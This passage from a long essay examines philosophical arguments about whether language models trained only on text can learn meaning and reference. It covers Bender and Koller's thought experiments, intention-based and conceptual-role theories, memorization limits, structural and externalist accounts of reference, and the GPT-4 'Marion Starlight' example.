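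GPT-3 had other weaknesses. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, it answered that a foot has two eyes and a blade of grass has one. But users found that it would flag nonsense questions if the prompt told it to. Marcus and Davis, who were sceptical of GPT-3, published 157 tests from August 2020. GPT-3 succeeded on 71, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16, but they called these totals essentially meaningless.

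Today's chatbots handle the bear prompt easily and can explain how the advice depends on the species. But they have learned from more than text. So had InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, for which about 40 contractors labelled training data. The original GPT-3 is still better evidence. Its answers refute the prediction about arithmetic and weaken the one about bears, but there may be a harder test that every text-only model would fail.

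### Java, unit tests and other concessions

Bender and Koller's other thought experiments test only whether a model can learn the meaning relation, without requiring invention or advice. In one, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of what any program does when it runs. The meaning of a program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, so the test is whether the model can give the output of a new program for a given input.

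In a companion case, a model gets English text and a large pile of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are "ridiculous" and unfair. They mean them to show what the training data lacks. (Some researchers have since tried to match text with images without paired examples.)

Colleagues pointed out a problem with the Java case. Programmers write unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether a function works. A file might define a function `add` and later contain the line

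`assertEquals(add(2, 3), 5)`

which says that the result should be 5. Real Java code is therefore full of inputs paired with outputs. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

That condition looks too strong. When a model has processed everything up to the comma before the 5, predicting the next token amounts to working out what `add(2, 3)` returns. *To Dissect an Octopus* makes this point and adds that nobody has to tell the model that unit tests are special. The essay also notes that programmers don't choose their test cases at random, so a model might confuse their habits with the rules of Java. Researchers have since used formal proofs to study how much a learner can get from tests of this kind, and others have trained small models on programs to see whether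 the models track what the programs do.

Bender and Koller also concede that their argument doesn't apply to models trained on pairs of sentences labelled as "entailed" or not, because the labels mark a relation of meaning and so go beyond form. But the labels are also text, and ordinary writing contains many phrases with a similar function, such as "in other words", "it follows that" and "you're contradicting yourself". If an explicit label can teach a model something about entailment, it's not obvious why these phrases couldn't.

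The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *To Dissect an Octopus* imagines that O, from listening alone, has placed every colour word on scales of light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of these terms mean. O then swims ashore, and A shows it examples of the two ends of each scale. O can now pick out lavender without ever having been shown anything lavender. According to the essay, O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land." Bender accepted in the same discussion that a "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could in principle take a learner a long way. Harnad's zebra example suggests the same. The disagreement is then about how large the toehold has to be, and whether built-in assumptions, like the one about sunshine in the toy language, could provide it.

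Bender and Koller also named a result that would seem to contradict them. In 2018 researchers built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to learn from. If such systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, form alone would apparently have been enough to learn meaning. But Bender and Koller also suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding, so no translation result could refute their view. Today's large models don't provide the test they described, because the web contains a great deal of translated text.

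### How children learn words

Bender and Koller cite evidence from developmental psychology against the claim, sometimes made in defense of language models, that children pick up language just by hearing it. Catherine Snow and colleagues noted in 1976 that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Patricia Kuhl found that infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

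Word learning seems to depend on joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. In one experiment, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new label from someone who was looking at the object with them, but not from someone who said it from behind a screen. Another study found larger vocabularies among toddlers whose caregivers more often named what the child was already looking at.

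This is good evidence against the claim about children but weaker evidence about machines, even though Bender and Koller conclude that we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from form either. The German programmes had pictures as well as speech, so a lack of visual input can't explain why the Dutch children failed. Kuhl's infants failed to learn a distinction between sounds, which is part of form rather than meaning. Language models learn form extremely well without interacting with anyone, so they evidently don't share all the limits of infants. Children outgrow those limits too, and learn many words from books once they can read.

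### Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from intentions

Bender and Koller's octopus can't refer to coconuts because it has never had anything to do with them. A common reply is that most people have had nothing to do with Aristotle and can still refer to him. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives an argument meant to withstand this reply: a speaker's intentions determine what a sentence means on a given occasion, models have no such intentions, so their outputs mean nothing.

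In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something in the window, mistakes it for an animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat and assumes she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that her statement isn't true. If it isn't, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though the situation suggested a cricket bat and all her listeners understood it that way.

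Pronouns work similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. Even a word like "tall" depends on a comparison. A five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall is tall if the speaker means tall for his age.

These cases show at most that a model's sentence might be ambiguous, not that it has no meaning, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a more general argument. Any string of sounds or letters could in principle mean anything, and what it does mean depends on a community's conventions. A speaker therefore has to pick out one set of conventions. In Canada "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, but in Britain it may be about a car. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that intentions have limits. Sita, for example, can't say this to Canadians in Toronto and mean the car, because she has no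 reason to expect them to understand.

The intentions they require are undemanding. Sita doesn't have to think about conventions or be able to state them. She has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a belief that contains the animal concept leads her to speak, she intends the animal. The question about a model is then whether anything inside it plays the same role.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that language models don't process text as language. Tokens often don't line up with meaningful units. Developers also use the same kind of network for protein structures and brain scans, and the network can't determine from the numbers which it is processing. Training rewards predicting tokens, so if a model has beliefs, they are about tokens. Some of these reasons would also apply to people. Sound reaches the ear without gaps between the words, and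 nerve cells send much the same kind of signal whether it started in the eye or the ear.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most specific reason is that a model has the same vector, or list of numbers, for both kinds of "bat". This is true only when the word enters the network. Each layer then changes the numbers using the preceding words. After "We heard squeaking in the attic. A bat", the activations for "bat" differ from those after "The cricketers were packing up. A bat". Researchers can train a probe to tell the two apart, then alter the activations and see whether the model then writes about wings or innings. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of intentions, the result would be relevant evidence, so a model's design and training can't settle the matter by themselves.

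They could reply that an internal state that accompanies talk of wings and caves still isn't about animals, because the numbers could be interpreted in endless other ways. But Sita's concept is presumably a pattern in her brain, and something has to make that pattern about animals too. If it is her experience of bats, the argument relies on contact with the world after all. If it is her place in a community of speakers, externalists will say that a model can inherit the reference of words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that inheriting a word's reference takes an intention to go on using it as others do. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke's observation that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. On their view, whether a model can inherit reference depends again on whether it has intentions.

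Proponents also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters and produce the same outputs, so the outputs can't depend on what the words mean. But it's difficult to change the meanings and keep the texts the same. If only "left" and "right" swapped meanings, the English sentence "most people are right-handed" would be false in the other language. Its speakers would write that most people are left-handed, and a model could pick up the difference. To keep every text the same, the meanings of many words would have to shift together so that true sentences stayed true and false ones stayed false. Philosophers can construct shifts like this, but the words end up standing for bizarre things, and the same method can also reassign what a person's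 thoughts are about.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply their conclusion even to "and", which doesn't refer to anything. A model may follow the word's logical rules perfectly, inferring "A and B" from A and B, and either one from "A and B". But they argue that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages. The pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if A and B stand for things that can be true or false, and they hold that a model's sentences don't stand for such things. This argument extends their conclusion to inferential semantics but gives no new reason to accept it.

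They don't deny that people learn things from chatbots. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out "A bat is stuck in the window", someone walking past would read it as English while knowing that the ant meant nothing. They call what the passerby reads into the trail "ersatz" meaning, and they think chatbot outputs have it too. When a chatbot replies that bats are mammals that can fly, readers take "bats" to mean the animal because that reading makes the reply relevant and probably true. Unlike Bender and Koller, they don't predict that a model's mistakes will eventually reveal that it hasn't learned meaning, because they think its replies could be flawless and still mean nothing.

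## The case that predicting text teaches how words and sentences relate

In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites, about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. People who hold this view usually argue from how hard text is to predict. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give the example of a conversation between two physicists. To predict the next word of that conversation well, a model needs to know a lot about physics as well as English.

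People write about a world in which things are connected, so what they write in one sentence affects what they are likely to write in the next. A model can't memorize all this text, so the most efficient way for it to predict well is to represent the connections that the text depends on. If this argument works, it shows that good prediction requires inferential semantics. It isn't meant to show that a model can identify the objects that words refer to, such as a coconut.

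### Why a model can't just memorize its corpus

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings of tokens. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts). If larger models store the same amount per parameter, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Developers have trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of storage per token.

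On real text, the models memorized until they reached capacity, then began to replace details of particular passages with general patterns. Søgaard illustrates the difference with a line from a Shakespeare sonnet, "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou", in which the next word is "viewest". Anyone who doesn't know the line by heart has to guess the word from how faces and mirrors are related, and Søgaard concludes that "such guessing requires semantics". He adds that anyone who denies that models have any inferential semantics would have to claim that they memorized all their inferences, which is hard to believe when they handle sentences they have never seen.

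### How much a model gains by using the clues

Suppose a story reads "The lights were off and nobody answered the bell, so Tomas decided that the shop was", and the next word is either "open" or "closed". Both words appear in much the same sentences, so a model that has learned only which words go with shops might give each a probability of 0.5. With a base-2 logarithm, the penalty would then be 1 bit.

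Now suppose that writers continue passages like this one with "closed" 95% of the time. A model that uses the clues gives "closed" a probability of 0.95 and "open" 0.05. Its penalty is 0.074 bits when the word is "closed" and 4.32 bits when it is "open", so on average it is

0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.29 bits.

The clues reduce the penalty by about 0.71 bits at each such word. If one token in 1,000 is such a word, the average penalty falls by only about 0.0007 bits per token.

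That is tiny, but it adds up over a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which contains 15 billion such words. Storing the answer to each one separately would take about 15 billion bits, more than half of what the 8-billion-parameter model can hold. Knowing what dark windows and unanswered bells generally suggest about a shop also takes up storage, but surely far less, and unlike the stored answers, it helps with new stories.

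Judging by the same numbers, a model may learn such things late. A rule of grammar that saves half a bit at every fifth token lowers the average penalty by 0.1 bits, about 140 times as much. Michaud and colleagues propose that a model learns separate skills roughly in order of how often it needs them, and that the number of training steps a skill takes is inversely proportional to that frequency. A skill needed at one token in 1,000 would then take 200 times as many steps as one needed at every fifth token.

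They tested this on a network that had to learn 500 small tasks, some much more common than others. It learned each task fairly suddenly, starting with the common ones, but its average penalty fell smoothly because the average hid the separate jumps. The pattern was less clear in their language models of real text, where most tokens became easier to predict in several stages, perhaps because each prediction draws on several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, also found sudden gains on groups of similar examples behind a smooth average, including in a model of English. So we can tell little from a model's average penalty about whether it has learned any particular piece of meaning. When the average falls from 2.5000 to 2.4993 bits, the model could have gone from guessing about every closed shop to getting nearly all of them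 right.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about the order in which models learn skills. It tested models from four families on 91 simple tasks at many points during training. The models first learned to copy text and to work out, in simple cases, which earlier word a phrase refers to. They then learned to change word forms, such as "run" to "running", followed by tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and then harder tasks that combine several steps. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order every time. The agreement was much weaker when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed one.

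This roughly fits the prediction, although working out what a phrase refers to partly depends on meaning, and the models learned simple cases of it early. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that models learn the grammar of phrases such as "let alone" and "not to mention" before their meaning.

### Conceptual-role theory

Conceptual-role theory implies that knowing how sentences relate is at least part of knowing what they mean. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, the theory holds that an expression's meaning is its role in a person's language or thinking, above all in inference. On this view, understanding "brother" means being ready to infer "Ivo is a brother" from "Ivo is a male sibling", and then to infer "Ivo has parents". The idea owes much to Wittgenstein's remark that a word's meaning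 is its use, and Wilfrid Sellars was arguably the first to make inference central to it.

One argument for the theory is that contact with the world isn't enough for understanding. A thermostat responds reliably to warmth, but it doesn't understand the word "warm" because it can't infer that warm things have a temperature and aren't cold. Another argument is that two terms can refer to the same substance but differ in what people infer from them. Someone who knows the terms "table salt" and "sodium chloride" can believe that table salt dissolves and doubt that sodium chloride does.

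In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply the theory to language models. They think Bender and Koller, who deny that the octopus knows what "coconut" means, simply assume that reference is the key to meaning. Many meaningful words, such as "justice" and "wit", have no obvious referent. A perpetual motion machine cannot exist, but people understand the phrase well enough to explain why.

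Even for concrete words, the referent may matter less than it seems. Postage stamps are usually small pieces of paper, but a country could make them of glass, make them bigger than a house, or sell them only online. They would still be postage stamps if people paid for them to have letters delivered. Similarly, most people who use f = ma know how force, mass and acceleration are related, but very little about what mass ultimately is.

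Piantadosi and Hill think that text can reveal such roles because people's concepts shape what they write. They compare inferring the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also mention a mathematical result showing that a record of one variable over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a changing system with many variables. No one has shown that the conditions for this result hold for thought and text, and Piantadosi and Hill use it mainly to show that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from text. Other researchers have since proved results about when text alone is enough to recover entailment.

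Their examples show that a word can be meaningful without a referent, but not that a whole vocabulary could be meaningful if none of its words were connected to anything. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", one of these examples, because they already know about aphids and accordions, as in Harnad's zebra example. People may also understand "justice" partly from experiences such as having someone take their share of a cake, and students who learn that f = ma have already pushed things.

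How much of a word's meaning a text-only model can learn depends on what counts as the word's role. On the "short-armed" version of the theory, only relations within language count, so a text-only model could in principle have everything it needs. On the "long-armed" version, the role of "red" also includes saying "red" on seeing a tomato and fetching the red cup when asked, and a text-only model lacks that part. Piantadosi and Hill are closer to the long-armed version, because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role and accept that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. They conclude that models have some of the meaning that people have, which is a much weaker claim than their title suggests.

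Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic circuit can follow the pattern of "and" without meaning anything by it. This is a problem mainly for the short-armed version. A pattern as simple as that of "and" will turn up in many places, but a circuit is much less likely to happen to match the patterns of "and", "brother", "closed" and thousands of other words together. Søgaard makes a related point when he requires a world model to cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts, just as an English-German dictionary needs more than two word pairs.

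*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) doubts that conceptual-role theory applies to language models at all, because their inferential patterns don't resemble the processing the theory describes. That may be right, but Piantadosi and Hill would say that finding out requires examining how a model's internal states relate to one another.

The theory also has trouble explaining how two people can mean the same thing by a word. No two people make exactly the same inferences with it, so on a strict reading they never mean the same thing. Defenders often answer that similar inferences are enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that comparing two people's inferences requires already knowing that they share the concepts in them. If similarity is nevertheless the right standard, whether a model means the same as a person by "brother" is probably a matter of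 degree.

### "Structure Before Collapse"

The argument from prediction assumes that training can find the structure that would improve prediction. The usual explanation relies on repeated contexts. If "San Francisco is famous for its" appears in a corpus before "skyscrapers", "beaches" and "restaurants", a model can learn that these three words have something in common. But a context of several hundred words almost never appears twice, so the model sees only one word follow it.

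Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that a theory from research on classifying images seems to conflict with what language models learn. The theory, called neural collapse, predicts that a network that learns one right label for each input will eventually place all the labels equally far apart. Its representation of a car would end up as far from that of a truck as from that of a dog. Yet language models clearly learn that "Mary broke the" calls for a rigid, inanimate object of moderate size.

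To see how this could happen, they trained small language models on artificial languages. In the simplest one, the right answer for the input "768 dark-red small-circle" is the single label "red-circle". The number makes each of the 800 inputs unique. There are eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. Nothing in the labels indicates that "red-circle" has more in common with "red-square" than with "blue-star".

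Early in training, the models nevertheless represented two inputs as more similar if they shared a colour or a shape, and as most similar if they shared both. In some models, these similarities accounted for nearly all the structure in the representations. After 10,000 passes through the data, much of this early structure had faded, and the representations had moved towards the equal spacing that the theory predicts. Both stages were clearest in the largest models, so the early structure wasn't caused by models being too small to keep the labels apart.

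The other two languages were a little more like English. In one, the classes of the subject and the verb together determined the object, much as "The cat devoured the" makes "tuna" more likely than "cookie". In the other, the word that determined the answer depended on the sentence's tree structure, so its position varied. In both, the models again grouped contexts by their hidden categories early on, and this grouping later weakened.

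Zhao and colleagues also analysed a simpler model that ignores word order. They proved that, under certain assumptions, its first training step moves its representations towards the shared categories. A plausible explanation is that each input is unique as a whole but its parts recur. "Dark-red" appears with circles and with stars, so what the model learns about it from one example carries over to others. Similarly, a new paragraph of text consists almost entirely of words that people have used before.

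This removes one reason for thinking that prediction couldn't teach a model about meaning, but it is far from a demonstration about real language models. The small models were trained on the same few examples thousands of times, whereas large ones are usually trained on most of their text only once, and Zhao and colleagues don't know whether the same stages occur there. Real text does contain short contexts that repeat, which may help. Zhao and colleagues also use "semantic" to mean only that similar contexts have similar representations, so a model could represent "open" and "closed" similarly without knowing that a shop can't be both at once.

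### Shortcuts

A model has limited storage, so it needs compact patterns, but not every compact pattern requires understanding the situation. Suppose that when "nobody" appears shortly before the choice between "open" and "closed", the answer is "closed" 90% of the time. A model that relies on this word alone has an average penalty of about 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that ignores all the clues and 0.29 bits for one that uses them all. The shortcut therefore gives the model about three quarters of the possible gain without any grasp of what dark windows suggest.

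About 0.18 bits remain at each such word, or 0.0002 bits per token. A perfect predictor would still have to go beyond the shortcut, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer when the text reads "Nobody wanted to leave, so the shop was still". But no real model is a perfect predictor, and training may end before these rarer cases have had much effect. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect models to learn more inferential semantics as they get better at prediction, but we can't use it to determine how much a particular model has learned. Researchers have found models using shortcuts on many tests that were supposed to require understanding.

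### Saba's argument from what writers leave out

Lenat, who built Cyc, thought that the most basic facts were too obvious to write down. In *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding* (The Gradient, 2021), Walid Saba turned this into an argument against learning from text. Speakers save effort by leaving out whatever they can assume their listeners know, which Saba calls the "missing text phenomenon". He argues that a machine lacks this shared knowledge, so it can't fill the gaps, and it can't learn the missing facts from text that leaves them out.

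Saba also claimed to have a proof that learning from data and understanding language are contradictory, because learning is a form of compression, while understanding an utterance means uncompressing it to recover what the speaker left out. This doesn't follow, because compressing data can help recover what is missing from it. For example, if a bus timetable has a few illegible entries, someone who notices that the buses leave every 20 minutes from 6:10 has compressed the timetable into one short rule, and can use that rule to fill in the missing times.

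The best part of Saba's essay is an example that resembles a Winograd schema. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small", "it" refers to the suitcase, but if the last word is "big", "it" refers to the trophy. Saba argued that "small" and "big" occur in the same contexts equally often, so the two sentences are statistically equivalent and statistics can't capture the difference. But the words that follow can differ. If the first sentence continues "so she swapped it for a larger", the next word is probably "suitcase". If the second continues "so she swapped it for a smaller", the next word is probably "trophy". To predict both, a model has to keep track of what "it" refers to.

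Saba estimated that a system would need to see about 40,000,000 variations of such a sentence to learn what "it" refers to. The estimate assumes that a system learns about bags, suitcases and briefcases separately. Language models represent words with similar uses in similar ways, so what they learn about suitcases partly carries over to briefcases. Their later success on the original Winograd schemas counts against Saba's prediction that they would fail, even if shortcuts helped them succeed.

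Saba also objects that neural networks handle only what words refer to and miss differences in how words present it. "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" refer to the same man, but swapping one for the other can turn a sensible sentence into a ridiculous one. This objection seems backwards for a text-only model. The two expressions appear in different contexts, so the model gets plenty of evidence that they work differently, but it has to infer that they refer to the same person.

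A model may be able to infer some of the missing facts, such as Lenat's rule that nobody eats while asleep, from indirect evidence. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Language models represent the months of the year in a circle, with December next to January. The circle largely remained even when the researchers removed all sentences that mention two months together from the statistics. They proved that this happens when a hidden variable governs which words occur together. For months, the hidden variable is presumably the time of year, which also affects how often people write about snow, harvests and exams.

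A fact can be missing from a corpus and still affect what is in it, but this isn't true of every fact. Hardly anyone records how hard you have to press an eggshell with your thumb to crack it, and very little of what people write would change if the force were slightly different. A model that knew the exact force would predict text no better than one that didn't, so training on prediction doesn't favour learning it. What writers choose to mention can also mislead, as it does with the colours of ordinary things.

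## Three accounts of how a model's words could refer to things

A model might learn from text that coconuts grow on palms and are hard to open, but Bender and Koller would still deny that it had learned what "coconut" refers to. Several philosophers and computer scientists think that a model's words can refer to things, though they disagree about what links those words to the world. The link might come from the way the model arranges its concepts, from the history of the words in its training text, or from the people who rate its answers.

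Søgaard sorts the debate by which of these sources people accept.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Reference through internal structure | Reference through the history of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | no | no | no |
| Inference only | yes | no | no |
| Structure | yes | yes | no |
| History | yes | no | yes |
| Feedback | yes | no | only for chatbots that learned from human feedback |
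| Søgaard's own | yes | yes | yes |

He puts Bender and Koller in the top row and Piantadosi and Hill in the row below. The other four rows contain views on which models have some link to the world.

### Structural match

On the structural account, the arrangement of a model's vectors resembles the world, even though the vector for "dog" doesn't itself resemble a dog. If that vector lies near "wolf" and far from "trout", and the animals are similar or different in the same pattern, then it can stand for dogs because of its place among the other vectors. Similarly, someone who recognizes the coastline on an unlabeled map can tell which dot is Lisbon.

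An old objection is that structure is too easy to match. The mathematician Max Newman raised it against Bertrand Russell in 1928, and Hilary Putnam later used a similar argument about language. Suppose a text consists of three sentences:

- Oslo is colder than Rome.
- Rome is colder than Cairo.
- Oslo is colder than Cairo.

On the ordinary reading, each name stands for its city, and "is colder than" stands for the pairs (Oslo, Rome), (Rome, Cairo) and (Oslo, Cairo). Now let "Oslo" stand for Cairo, "Rome" for Oslo and "Cairo" for Rome. If we make the same substitutions in the pairs, "is colder than" stands for (Cairo, Oslo), (Oslo, Rome) and (Cairo, Rome). The first sentence, "Oslo is colder than Rome", is now about Cairo and Oslo. That pair is on the new list, so the sentence is still true, and the other two sentences are still true for the same reason.

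This works for any reshuffling π of the objects and any relation R. Define a new relation

R′ = {(π(x), π(y)) : (x, y) ∈ R}.

Then (π(x), π(y)) is in R′ exactly when (x, y) is in R, so every sentence keeps its truth value. More text doesn't help, because the same reshuffling applies to new sentences. R′ has nothing to do with temperature, but the structure of the text doesn't rule it out.

Søgaard replies that a model's structure includes the distances between things, measured in a fixed way by the cosine, as well as which things are related. Say the model places "Oslo" and "Rome" 0.5 apart, "Rome" and "Cairo" 0.3 apart, and "Oslo" and "Cairo" 0.8 apart. The cities' average temperatures are roughly 6, 16 and 22 degrees, so the same pairs differ by 10, 6 and 16 degrees, in the same proportions as the distances. There are six ways to pair the three names with the three cities, and only the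 ordinary one keeps these proportions. After the reshuffling, "Oslo" and "Cairo", which are 0.8 apart, would stand for Cairo and Rome, which differ by only 6 degrees.

The reply depends on the arrangement being asymmetric. If the temperatures were 6, 14 and 22 degrees, and the model's distances matched them, swapping "Oslo" and "Cairo" would leave the match intact. A vocabulary of many thousands of words probably has few such symmetries.

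A bigger gap is that the reply specifies how to measure distance in the model but not in the world. The same three numbers would fit three kettles that cost 6, 16 and 22 euros. Someone could also invent a "distance" between cities that fits the reshuffled names. Søgaard rules out invented relations by requiring that people can interpret the relations in a world model, such as distance in space or time. But people can also interpret the price of a kettle, and the requirement comes from us rather than from the model's structure.

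Søgaard borrows a test from the philosopher Nicholas Shea to rule out accidental matches. The system has to rely on the relations among its internal states, the matching relations in the world have to matter for the system's task, and the match has to directly explain why the system succeeds. This test would exclude the kettles. If a model uses its distances to answer questions about the weather, it succeeds because they match temperatures, and kettle prices are irrelevant. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that people decide which explanation counts as direct partly by what they find simple, which is an odd thing for reference to depend on.

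Søgaard thinks language models pass. They draw analogies by adding and subtracting vectors, so they use their internal geometry, and several studies have found that models perform better when their structure more closely matches that of models for other languages or databases of facts. This correlation is weaker evidence than he needs, since better training could improve both performance and the match. It would be more convincing to disturb the match and check whether the model makes the expected mistakes.

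He claims only what he calls weak referential semantics, in which a model's representations match some other representation of the world, such as the internal states of an image model. Strong referential semantics would be a link to the world itself. One of his arguments for the weak kind is that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries without any translated text, which he thinks would be impossible if models had learned only how expressions relate to one another. This doesn't seem to follow, because English and Portuguese speakers draw much the same inferences from "dog" and "cão", and those inferential relations could be enough to match the two vocabularies. Measured similarities between text models and image models are better evidence, because images are not words.

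### Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start with a speaker whose beliefs about one person are true of another. Luke is taking a logic class and has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete."

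Luke's message is false, so he must be talking about Peano, not Gödel. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, so if a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, he would be talking about Gödel and his message would be true. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's words refer to Peano because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back, through a long chain of speakers and writers, to Peano himself.

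This is externalism, which Putnam and Saul Kripke made influential in the 1970s. In another of Putnam's examples, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", because they leave it to experts to determine which trees the word covers. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, the statement is therefore false.

Externalism changes the argument about form because the strings in a training corpus have histories, and a history can fix what a word refers to even for a user who knows nothing about it. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community that uses them to refer, not on whether it has experience with coconuts or mathematicians. They leave open whether models belong to such a community. Belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the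 community does, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny a model can have.

To make membership seem possible, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He somehow becomes fluent and writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is human, so we take for granted that he has thoughts and wants to get out. The example shows that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but we can conclude less from it about a system when people dispute whether that system has any thoughts.

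Mandelkern and Linzen point out that they are also asking a different question from Bender and Koller, who ask whether a model can learn what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words it produces refer to anything, which requires much less. For example, Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke couldn't pick Peano out of a photograph.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history alone can't explain what it refers to. Explaining why "water" refers to H₂O involves explaining why it doesn't refer to something else. History explains why it doesn't refer to some lookalike liquid on another planet, since our ancestors never came across any. But it doesn't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen, which was also present every time people drank, washed in or pointed at water.

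Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously help, because their use of "water" also varies. A chemist who wants a warm water bath means something less exact than one who is studying isotopes. Kripke, like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, thought that inheriting a name's reference requires an intention to preserve it. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either is true.

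A model treats "water" and "oxygen" differently. It will continue a text about water with rivers and thirst, and a text about oxygen with lungs and combustion. A theory can answer Ostertag by letting this difference help fix reference, but it then no longer relies on history alone.

### Photocopiers and Marion Starlight

If a place in the right causal chain is enough for words to refer, then a photocopier's output refers too. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, think that it does. They develop a proposal by the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who regards language models as a cultural technology like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no ideas of their own. If a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and a faulty photocopier copies it by accident, the name on the copy still refers to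 Shakespeare, because it comes from a name that the biographer wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference.

Unlike photocopiers, language models write sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how such sentences could have meaning, Lederman and Mahowald consider simpler programs. One draws single words from a corpus at random. Each word is a copy, so each can refer, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they don't count the result as a meaningful sentence because the word order is accidental. Another program takes a real sentence and replaces the name, which might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of a sentence that someone wrote.

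Grammatical structure isn't quite enough, since a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald think that modern models also preserve intelligibility. Trained on intelligible text, they produce intelligible text, and they would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit its meaning from the corpus, even though nobody wrote it.

Newly coined names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, grew paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. Probably nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't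 have inherited its reference from the corpus.

Perhaps a person's intentions determine what a model's words refer to. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who gave feedback during training, the developers, the prompt writer and the reader, and find a difficulty with each. For instance, the prompt writer can't be essential if a program could produce the same prompt by chance and "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre. A simpler explanation is that the model itself intended the name to refer to him. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that, on this view, such cases are evidence that models have intentions.

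The example is less clear than they suggest. GPT-4 also credited Marion Starlight with a famous pamphlet for the third estate. The best-known such pamphlet is by Emmanuel Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades, and several of the other details fit Louis de Saint-Just as well as Robespierre. GPT-4 may have settled on Robespierre before it wrote the name "Marion Starlight", or it may have added one plausible revolutionary detail after another. Follow-up questions could help distinguish these possibilities, as could a probe for Robespierre in a model's activations where the name first appears. Even if a model had settled on him by then, it might only have learned a common practice from riddles and fiction, where writers introduce a nickname and then describe the person it belongs to.

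### Baggio and Murphy's rejoinder

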